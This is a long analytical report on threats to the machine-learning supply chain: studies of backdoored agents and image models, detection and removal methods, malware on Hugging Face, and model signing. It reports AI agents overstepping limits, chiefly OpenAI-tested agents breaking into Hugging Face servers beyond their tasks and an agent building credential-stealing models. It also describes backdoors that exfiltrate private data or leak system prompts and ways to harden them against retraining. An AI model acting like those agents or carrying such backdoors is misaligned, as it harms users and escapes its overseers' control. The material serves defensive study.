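A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent because it can trigger an action as well as a wrong answer. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents with a backdoor that sent a user's private information to the attacker's server. They fine-tuned the compromised models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. On airline customer-service tasks, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On web-browsing tasks, it succeeded every time, although the clean examples came from the same collection as the original poisoned ones.

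Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with agents that repair software. A comment in the code triggered the hidden behaviour, which was to upload a file of credentials. The attack always worked before fine-tuning. After 3,000 fine-tuning updates on recordings of successful repairs, it worked 8% of the time in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

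The developer in this experiment then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a high reward. This changed the three rates by at most one percentage point. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left a backdoor in place. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared in training, so the hidden behaviour never lowered the reward.

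An attacker can harden a backdoor against further training before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight model, without using the developer's data. The backdoor worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Hardening helped less in the other two models, where the final rates were 22% and 36%.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues studied a backdoor triggered only by the length of the input. It made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. The backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. Such a trigger can go off without an attacker present, because the input grows as a conversation continues. In a separate test without later fine-tuning, the model produced a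 command to email the conversation to an outsider in 24 of 32 conversations of at least 700 tokens.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor for image models that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 0.01% of aerial photographs before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, even though the user's data were clean and all layers were trained. Four older attacks reached between 2% and 22% in the same test. A user who checked this model thoroughly, but only before fine-tuning, would not have found the backdoor.

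Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested fine-tuning as a way for a defender to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into the suspect model. In 115 runs, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. The original backdoor survived unchanged in about 15% of runs and partially in 10%. In the other 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting.

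| Experiment | Model | Later training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, airline tasks | Qwen2.5 | 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples | above 90% | above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web tasks | Qwen2.5 | thousands of clean examples | 100% | 100% |
| Wen and colleagues | probably Gemma-3-4B | probably 3,000 news articles | nearly 100% | about 40% |
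| Zhan and colleagues, not hardened | Qwen coding models, 3 to 30 billion weights | 3,000 updates on clean recordings | 100% | 7% to 20% |
| Jin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | clean aerial photographs | 0.01% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | a second backdoor | about 100% | erased in about 56% of runs |

### Why the results differ

An attack's success depends partly on how much of the model the user trains. Jin and colleagues cite an older attack, Latent Backdoor, whose success rate fell from 99% to zero when the user trained every layer instead of leaving the early ones frozen. This is a problem for a small clinic because the cheapest method, training only a new last layer, preserves every layer that could contain a trigger detector. LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, and the newer attack succeeded 55% of the time with it in a single run by Jin and colleagues.

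The attacker also has to guess what the model will be used for. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor with aerial photographs from one collection, and it worked on 87% of aerial photographs from another. A second backdoor, prepared with pictures of house numbers, worked on 45% of such pictures. When the user instead fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, the rate fell to 0.04%, even though both tasks have the same ten possible answers.

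The two agent studies may have reached different results partly because their clean data differed in how closely it resembled the attacker's. Only 70 of the clean examples in the airline test were about airlines, and the rest covered general tool use, whereas Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of work that the backdoor targeted. But this doesn't explain the web-browsing result, where the backdoor survived even though the clean data closely matched the attacker's.

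Another part of the contrast may lie in what the researchers counted. Zhan and colleagues generated one response per test. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task with many steps. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of running the hidden command at each step, and the trigger stays in view for ten steps. The chance that it runs the command at least once is

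1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

if the steps are independent. A backdoor that looks mostly erased by one measure could therefore look almost intact by the other.

Success rates for images can be misleading too. Jin and colleagues tested models that search microscope images of lymph nodes for cancer, assuming an attacker who wanted the answer "no tumour". By the usual measure, Latent Backdoor succeeded on 57% of images with ResNet-50. But many of those images showed no tumour, or showed one that the model would have missed anyway. The trigger made the model miss a tumour it would otherwise have recognised in only 1.9% of the tumour images. For the newer attack, the same correction lowers the rate from 92% to 72%, which would still be a serious danger to patients.

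### Finding a backdoor

The simplest check is to test the model's behaviour, but an ordinary accuracy test rarely reveals tampering because the trigger is rare by design. If one input in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test on 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, and the tester would then have to notice a single odd answer.

More specialised tests examine how the output changes when the input is altered. STRIP, for example, mixes each input with random text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. Wen and colleagues found that STRIP detected their length trigger only when the added text made the input long enough to activate it. With short inputs, the backdoored model's answers varied about as much as a clean model's.

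Trigger search looks for a word or pattern that has the same strong effect on many different inputs. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, illustrate the signs it relies on with BERT, a language model that represents a text as a list of numbers. They compared these lists on a similarity scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction:

| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
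|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary texts and texts with the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

In the backdoored model, the trigger almost wipes out the differences between texts. The search tests words from a list of 7,000 for this effect. Zhao and colleagues report that it found at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 language models. They also explain that some earlier detectors failed after fine-tuning because those detectors recorded what a triggered text looked like inside the pretrained model, and fine-tuning changes that pattern. The trigger word stays the same, so a user can still block it.

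A search for trigger words cannot find a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Wen and colleagues tried BAIT, which searches for suspicious outputs instead, and it also missed their backdoor. They don't claim that length triggers are undetectable, and a tester who considered the possibility could ask the same question at several lengths and compare the answers.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-inspection method called *Watch the Weights*, which compares a model's weights with those of its base model, summarises the main changes, and flags any input that activates those changes in an unusual way. The method caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so it did about as well as flagging every task would have. The researchers attribute the false alarms to calibrating the method with examples of normal use that were too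 unlike the real tasks.

Even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector finds 98.3% of backdoors but also flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag about 98 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable for a hub that can examine each flagged model by hand, but not for a clinic.

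### Removing a backdoor

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one anyway. Jin and colleagues tested seven detection and removal methods on their own attack. All the results are for ResNet-50 except the last, which is for CLIP models:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | searches for a trigger for each possible answer | flagged one of five fine-tuned models, for the wrong answer |
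| DECREE | searches for a trigger in a pretrained model | flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | removes units that are inactive on clean pictures | 60% attack success after fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | retrains the model with a clean one as a reference | below 4% at first, 7% to 47% after further fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | reconstructs triggers and trains the model to ignore them | 82% after fine-tuning |
| DeDe | rejects suspicious inputs | rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures |
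| CLIP-Inspector | searches for and repairs backdoors in CLIP models | flagged all five models, 2% attack success after repair |

Fine-Pruning shows that removing a backdoor can damage a model. When the researchers pruned a model that had already been fine-tuned, attack success fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy also fell, from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored accuracy to 92% but raised attack success to 48%, so the method had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. CLIP-Inspector avoided this trade-off, with 95% accuracy after the repair, but it works for only one kind of model.

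The two-step method that Huang and colleagues studied works better than its first step alone. After installing a second backdoor, the defender trains it away with examples that pair its trigger with a harmless response. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time, although the first step had already erased many of them. Training the model to simply complete the user's task when the known trigger appeared lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model, in which case the first step erased only about 36% of them.

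Huang and colleagues also found signs that the inner layers of one model cleaned with this method still responded to the original trigger, even though the trigger no longer changed the model's behaviour. The experiments do not show whether later training could reconnect that response to a harmful action, but the backdoor's return after pruning is a reason for caution.

### What cryptography proves about detection

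The failure of particular detectors leaves open whether somebody could build one that always works. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They have separate results for defenders who can only query a model and for those who can read its weights:

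| What the defender has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any queries | any classifier | secure digital signatures exist |
| All weights and the training data | networks built on random Fourier features | a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| All weights and the training data | simple networks with one layer of random ReLU units | a problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard |

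The first and most general result is that no efficient program with access to both the original classifier and the backdoored one can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy, and no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a mild assumption because much of internet security already depends on them.

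The results for defenders who can read the weights are more surprising, but they cover only simple networks in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. Nobody has proved the same for a ResNet18 or a large language model trained in the usual way. The proofs also show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. The backdoors in the experiments above were not of this kind, and existing tools detected some of them.

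Goldwasser and colleagues also show that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The threat to fine-tuning is limited because the conversion adds parts to the network, so the result could not be supplied as weights for a fixed design such as ResNet18. A user who fine-tuned the converted network would also notice that it had learned nothing.

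A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The paper discusses running the model on many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This can stop a trigger that depends on very small changes from working, but only under certain conditions, and every use of the model takes more computation.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

Most of these success rates come from the attacks' designers, who chose the model, the trigger and the clean training. A paper about an attack that fails is also harder to publish. The older attacks that scored between 2% and 22% in tests by Jin and colleagues had done much better in some of their designers' own tests. But Jin and colleagues also had little reason to get the best out of their competitors' methods.

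Evaluations of defences have the same weakness. The 98.3% for *Patronus* comes from its designers, and an attack's designers ran the test in which six of the seven defences in the table above did badly. Some research groups, such as the ServiceNow team behind *Malice in Agentland* and the study of decontamination, work on both attacks and defences, which may reduce the bias. A test would be more convincing if an independent group chose the models and neither side could adjust its method afterwards.

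Planting a backdoor can also make a model perform worse. The 30-billion-weight model that Zhan and colleagues used solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before they inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. Few developers would choose the weakened model over an untampered one. Other backdoors, such as those for traffic signs, barely reduced performance, so this is an obstacle for only some attackers.

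The attacker must then persuade people to download the model, guess roughly what they will use it for, and get the trigger into their inputs. The last step is easy if the model reads web pages or other people's code. It is much harder if the model reads photographs that a clinic takes itself. Few people would also have a motive to hide a condition such as a yeast infection.

Documented cases are scarce, and none of the experimental papers discussed here reports finding a trained-in backdoor released by an outside attacker. *Patronus* cites PoisonGPT as a supply-chain attack, but PoisonGPT was a 2023 demonstration in which the security company Mithril Security altered a language model to state a false fact. Criminals may have little use for backdoors in weights while they can hide ordinary malicious code in model files.

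However, a successful backdoor would leave little evidence, because even the wrong answers it causes look like ordinary mistakes. The scarcity of known cases would be more reassuring if someone had searched the most popular base models with a detector that had passed independent tests.

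## Attacks on the sites that host and distribute models

An attacker who wants passwords can put ordinary malicious software among a model's files and wait for someone to open them, which is easier than training a backdoor into the model. Security companies regularly find malicious software on Hugging Face, whereas researchers know trained-in backdoors mainly from their own experiments.

Press reports often use the word "backdoor" both for code that runs on the user's computer and for behaviour that a model has learned. The Next Web (2026), for example, writes that the security firms JFrog and ReversingLabs found models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face in 2024. These backdoors were of the first kind.

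### Weights files that run code

For years, developers saved most PyTorch models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. A program that opens a stranger's pickle file may therefore run the stranger's code before it reads any weights. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the hub warns of this risk in its documentation.

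Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem because it cannot express instructions. The file begins with a header that lists each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. For the last layer of the clinic's ResNet18, the header would contain two entries:

| Block | Shape | Bytes per number | Position in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the two outputs | 2 × 512 | 4 | bytes 0 to 4,096 |
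| Constants added to the two outputs | 2 | 4 | bytes 4,096 to 4,104 |

The loading program copies these bytes into memory and never executes them. To run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the loading program, which is much harder than writing an instruction into a pickle file.

A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, because altered weights are also just numbers. The format also covers only the weights, and a model's repository (its page and files on the hub) usually contains other files.

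### Extra code and borrowed names

Some models have an architecture that the usual loading library doesn't support, so their publishers include Python files that define it. To run these files, users have to turn on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Tens of thousands of repositories on public hubs contain such code. Most of it is presumably harmless, so users can easily get used to turning the option on. The code can run before the program reads any weights, in which case storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect the user.

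Language models often come with a chat template, a short script that puts a conversation into the format required by the model. The transformers library runs these scripts in a restricted environment, but some software for serving models does not.

Attackers can also imitate a known publisher. Anyone can open an account with a plausible name, copy the description of a popular model and upload different files.

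Even a user who enters the correct name can download a malicious model, because the files under that name can change after the user has come to trust it. `from_pretrained()` finds a model by the names of its account and repository, and it fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another. An attacker can upload a new version by stealing the publisher's access token, a code that lets a program act on behalf of an account. If a publisher deletes an account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name, the stranger can upload files that existing programs will then download. Index datasets have the same problem when the web domains they link to expire.

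| Attack | What the user has to do | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | load the weights | yes |
| Code in extra Python files | turn on `trust_remote_code` | no |
| Malicious program offered as an installer | run the program | no |
| Altered weights under a trusted name | load the weights | no |

### The fake Privacy Filter

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an impersonation that the AI security company discovered on 7 May 2026. Someone using the account name Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program installed software that steals passwords and other credentials. Because users started the program themselves, safetensors would not have protected them.

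The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatically generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

The account names are good evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. Still, 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four a second, while the average model in the download logs that Longpre and colleagues studied had about 2,600 downloads over five years. Even a real download did no harm until the user ran the program on a Windows computer. The number of victims is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

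HiddenLayer also found six older repositories, all uploaded on 24 April under another account, that contained nearly the same malicious program. Five had names that included "GGUF", the format in which llama.cpp reads compressed models. The attacker was apparently imitating the hobbyists and small companies that repackage popular models. People are used to downloading such copies from accounts they don't know, so an unfamiliar one would not have deterred them.

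Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarises a JFrog report, published on 24 November 2026, on malicious models that JFrog believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. A new account offered what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but the files contained code for stealing credentials instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it and sent the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face. This leak allowed JFrog to identify the agent as ARTEX, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person directing it remains unknown.

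The first model had malicious code in both pickle files and extra Python files. PyTorch 2.6 and later block such pickle files by default. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights. It relied on the extra Python files, so a scanner that inspects pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

Hugging Face disabled all of the attacker's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the repositories were fake models. Nine were malformed test files, and the other two were apparently for storing stolen data.

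### What the totals count

Published counts of unsafe or malicious models differ enormously. Protect AI, a company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about one model in 77, according to The Next Web. An unconfirmed report from November 2026 describes a scan of 3,273,389 repositories that found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them.

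Differences in definition probably explain most of this gap. A file can be classed as unsafe because it can run code, even if its code is harmless. The number of models examined is also uncertain, because four million is about twice the number usually given for Hugging Face. Protect AI may have counted several versions of the same model.

heise online describes two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Two scanners found no problem, and a third apparently failed to recognise the file as a pickle. The models looked like a test of the method, not an attempt to infect anyone.

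Some totals include abuse that has little to do with models. In November 2026 JFrog reported at least 3,501 fake Spaces (web applications hosted by Hugging Face) and 201 model repositories. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, these pages advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors to a password stealer on another site. Some of the model repositories were empty, and the victims were gamers who never loaded a model. The attackers also gave their own pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, about 340,000 stars, so popularity is easy to fake there too.

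Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes an attacker who stored malicious programs on Hugging Face and put stolen data in private datasets there, but whose victims had installed an infected JavaScript package from somewhere else.

### What a scan can detect

A scanner can compare files with known malware and flag pickle instructions that a weights file should not need. It is less reliable when the harmful code is new or is downloaded only after the program starts. The fake Privacy Filter downloaded its harmful code this way, so the attacker could change what the program did without altering the repository. A malware scanner also cannot detect a backdoor trained into a model's weights, because the file contains only numbers and no suspicious code.

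A single scan also misses repositories that appear and disappear between scans. One that is online for 18 hours has only an 11% chance of being there when a weekly scan takes place. The average number of malicious repositories online at any time is

number online = number uploaded per day × days each one stays online.

If five repositories were typically online at once, as in the November scan, and each stayed online for 18 hours (0.75 days), attackers would be uploading 5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7 a day, or more than 2,400 a year. If each stayed online for a year, attackers would be uploading only five a year. The scan is therefore of little use for estimating the number of attacks unless one also knows how long the repositories had been online.

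False alarms also waste time. If an analyst needed ten minutes to check each of the 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged, the work would take about 8,600 hours, or more than four years for one person working full time. Users see many warnings about harmless files and may learn to ignore them.

In the cases above, the attackers uploaded new repositories and hoped people would choose them, rather than altering a model that many developers already used. These attacks show that putting malicious files on a hub takes little effort. The fourth premise requires that altering a popular component also take little effort, which these attacks do not show.

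### An official package with changed content

An attack on Microsoft in November 2026 targeted the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site from which programmers download Python software. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), someone published two versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package containing code that steals credentials. The framework worked as usual, and the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never used the framework.

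Three security companies caught the two malicious versions, and PyPI quarantined both. The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so blocking one file didn't end the attacker's access to the account. All versions of the package together get 192,534 downloads a month, or about 6,400 a day, but these figures don't measure how many people installed the malicious ones.

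The code also copied users' Hugging Face credentials. If any of these allowed changes to a popular model, an attacker could replace the model and keep its name.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker who controls the hub might be able to change many publishers' models at once. Hugging Face has reported at least two intrusions into its systems. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to secrets on its Spaces platform (Gülen, 2024, *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked*). These secrets are passwords and keys that let an application use other services.

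The second intrusion was larger. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The most detailed account of what they reached is the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers the state of public models and software three days after the intrusion ended. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, repeats the company's later finding about customers' data. Together they give this picture:

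| Part of Hugging Face | What happened |
|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | agents ran their own commands on 41 of them |
| Clusters (groups of connected servers) | agents gained administrator-level access to one and a privileged foothold in another |
| The company's private code | agents downloaded four repositories |
| Customers' datasets | agents accessed five |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
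| Software that Hugging Face publishes | Hugging Face checked it and found it clean |

The names and files of the five datasets suggest that they concerned the hacking tests the agents were trying to pass. The only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It later concluded that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

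This conclusion depends mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation, in which it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with help from outside specialists. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July and that they focused on how the agents worked together. Their analysis is therefore not an independent check of the models on the hub.

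The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks, so they had no obvious reason to change anyone's model, but an attacker with the same access and a different goal might have tried. According to OpenAI's report, an agent had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. Anyone with those credentials could have published altered files under the users' names, even without the wider breach.

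It is unclear whether the agents could also have replaced the most popular models, because administrator access to one cluster does not necessarily include access to the storage that holds the weights. With that access, they could have exposed many people quickly. Longpre and colleagues' logs average more than a million downloads a day, so users would have downloaded models more than two million times in the two days from 11 to 13 July. This is an upper limit on exposure because it assumes that the agents altered every model at once.

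Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had given the agents access, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious warning now reaches staff within minutes any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

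These changes make a similar intrusion less likely, but they do not help a user recognise an altered model if another attacker succeeds. To do that, the user needs to check the file independently of the hub, for example by verifying a signature from the publisher.

### Comparison with poisoned data and weights

Reports of malicious software are more common than reports of poisoned data or backdoored weights. Security companies reported several separate malware campaigns on Hugging Face in 2026 alone, whereas the studies of the other two threats report few or no real attacks.

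But malicious software is also much easier to find than a backdoor in a model's weights. It has to run commands, read files and send data somewhere, and each step can leave a trace. A backdoor produces only an occasional wrong answer. Suppose attackers publish 100 malicious programs and 100 backdoored models, and investigators find 90% of the programs but only 1% of the backdoors. The investigators would report 90 programs and one backdoor, although the two attacks were equally common.

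The same reasoning shows how many backdoored models could exist if investigators had found none. If each has a chance *d* of being discovered, the chance of missing all *n* of them is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The next table gives the largest *n* for which this chance is still at least 5%:

| Chance of discovering each backdoored model | Largest number consistent with finding none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
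| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to Hugging Face. If hardly anyone checks the models there, hundreds could be malicious, though that would still be a small share of the two million hosted.

The difference in motive suggests that backdoored weights really are rarer. A thief can use or sell a stolen password the same day, while a backdoor is useless until somebody deploys the model. A poisoned dataset takes even longer to become useful to an attacker, because somebody must first train a model on it. A government seeking lasting influence over one organisation's systems might accept the delay, and would also have the most reason to choose a method that leaves few traces.

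## What a user can verify about a dataset or model

A user who downloads a model can try to verify three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the file is the one its publisher released (integrity), how the publisher made the model (provenance), and that the model behaves as claimed (behaviour). The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide written by staff of companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, uses similar categories for the claims a publisher can sign.

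### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose a university trains a fungus classifier on a public set of images that someone has poisoned, so that the model outputs "no fungus" whenever a picture contains a small white square. The university doesn't notice the backdoor, and it signs and publishes the model. A clinic that checks the signature will correctly conclude that it has the university's file, but the check won't reveal the backdoor.

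The table compares this case with three others:

| What happened | Integrity check | Provenance record | Ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaces the university's file on the hub | fails | no longer matches the file | may pass |
| The university trains on poisoned images and signs the result | passes | accurate, and names the image set | passes |
| A stranger copies the model's description and signs a different file | passes if the user accepts the stranger's signature | contains whatever the stranger claims | may pass |
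| An attacker steals the university's signing key | passes | can be false | may pass |

In the second case, once somebody discovers the poisoned images, the clinic can learn from the provenance record that its model is affected.

### Fixed versions

A hash, a short code that changes whenever a file changes, is the easiest way to check a file's integrity. A program that loads a model from a hub can use one by specifying the model's commit identifier, which the hub's software calculates from the content and which always refers to the same files. A label such as "v1.0.0" gives little more protection than the default of loading the latest version, because the publisher, or someone who has taken over the account, can move the label to different files.

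Few projects use these identifiers. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel scanned the top 50,000 open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's transformers library. They classed 1,618 of these as unsafe because their references could change, 48 as partly safe and two as safe. Their headline figure of 99% matches these counts only if the partly safe projects are grouped with the unsafe ones; otherwise the share is 97%.

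Hinds and Kammel scanned source code without running it, so they could not tell whether a company runs the software from a stored copy of the model. The scan also provides little evidence of how much damage an altered model could do in each project. Hinds and Kammel have an interest in the result because they wrote a rule for the security scanner Bandit that flags changeable references, but they published their code so that others can repeat the count. The survey is good evidence that developers rarely specify a fixed version, but weaker evidence of how many working systems would load an altered model.

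Fixing a version takes one extra line of code. The main drawback is that the project no longer receives corrections automatically, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers seldom revisit their models. Hinds and Kammel call fixed references "immune to upstream manipulation", but this is true only of changes made after the developer chose the version. If that version already had a backdoor, the project will keep loading it.

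### Signatures

A hash doesn't help a user who gets it from the same place as the file, because an attacker who controls the hub can replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem because only someone with the publisher's private key can produce it. The publisher keeps that key secret and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

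1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It lists the hashes and signs the whole list.
3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file alongside the model.
4. The user's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

Because one signature covers all the files, an attacker cannot keep the signed weights and swap the configuration. The user's software should also reject files not on the list, or an attacker could add a malicious script.

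Hashing a model takes little computation. At one gigabyte a second, a 16 GB model takes 16 seconds to hash. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes over half an hour, but a computer can hash several files at once.

Managing keys is harder, because a thief who copies a private key can sign anything. The standard therefore also works with Sigstore, a free service that replaces the long-lived key with a certificate that expires soon after the publisher logs in and signs. To forge a signature, an attacker would then have to take over the publisher's login.

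The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The account that published the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files with a signature valid for that account. The Coalition for Secure AI guide claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true only for users who check the signature and have learned the publisher's identity from a source other than the hub.

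*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how often publishers signed their files in 2023:

| Site | Signing required | Share signed | Valid share of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | yes | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | no | 1.0% | not measurable |
| PyPI (Python software) | no, and withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
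| Hugging Face (models) | no | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, 296 of 2.02 million changes to models, or about one in 6,800, had a valid signature. Voluntary signing is more common on GitHub but still unusual. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 9.65% of the changes that users uploaded themselves.

The contrast with Maven Central suggests that requiring signatures increases adoption far more than making them optional. Even with that requirement, more than a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central failed verification, almost always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing one. If harmless failures are that common, users will learn to ignore the warning that a real attack would also produce.

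The Hugging Face figures predate the OpenSSF standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that the standard is also built into Google's Kaggle. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the largest hub, it could introduce model signing there too.

### Compressed copies

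Many people run a model that a third party has quantized. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The third party can sign the quantized copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest third party can just as validly sign a backdoored copy.

The remedy is to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai write the compressed file as

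*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *T* is the compression process, *W* the original weights, *θ* the settings, *C* the calibration data that indicate which weights matter most, and *M* the other parts, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *E* is the environment: the version of the compression program, how someone built it and the type of computer. If all five inputs are known, anyone can recompute *Q* and check that its hash matches.

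Programmers already do this for ordinary software. Over 96% of packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when someone rebuilds them under different conditions.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in the GGUF format and found none that recorded enough to repeat the compression exactly. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the environment in which the compression was run. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the 198, but the compression instructions were incomplete.

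Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files in four of the repositories from the published information alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Using a non-default compiler setting made the results agree across the machines they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. Repackagers could therefore make their files checkable with almost no loss of quality.

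If two compressed copies of a model don't match exactly, a user could check for suspiciously large differences between them. This test could miss tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, because different computers round numbers differently and the tampering could be mistaken for these harmless differences. The test did not detect a targeted change at all.

An exact match shows only that the repackager compressed the original honestly. A backdoor in the original weights passes into every faithful copy. An attacker can also design weights that behave normally at full precision and badly after compression, and a user who repeats the compression will reproduce the bad behavior.

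### Bills of materials and lineage tests

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. For the yeast detector, it would name COCO, YOLOv5s, bestYeast701.pt, the university's own images and the software that loads the finished model. It is mainly useful in a recall. If somebody found a backdoor in YOLOv5s, a clinic could search the list in seconds instead of tracing its model's history by hand.

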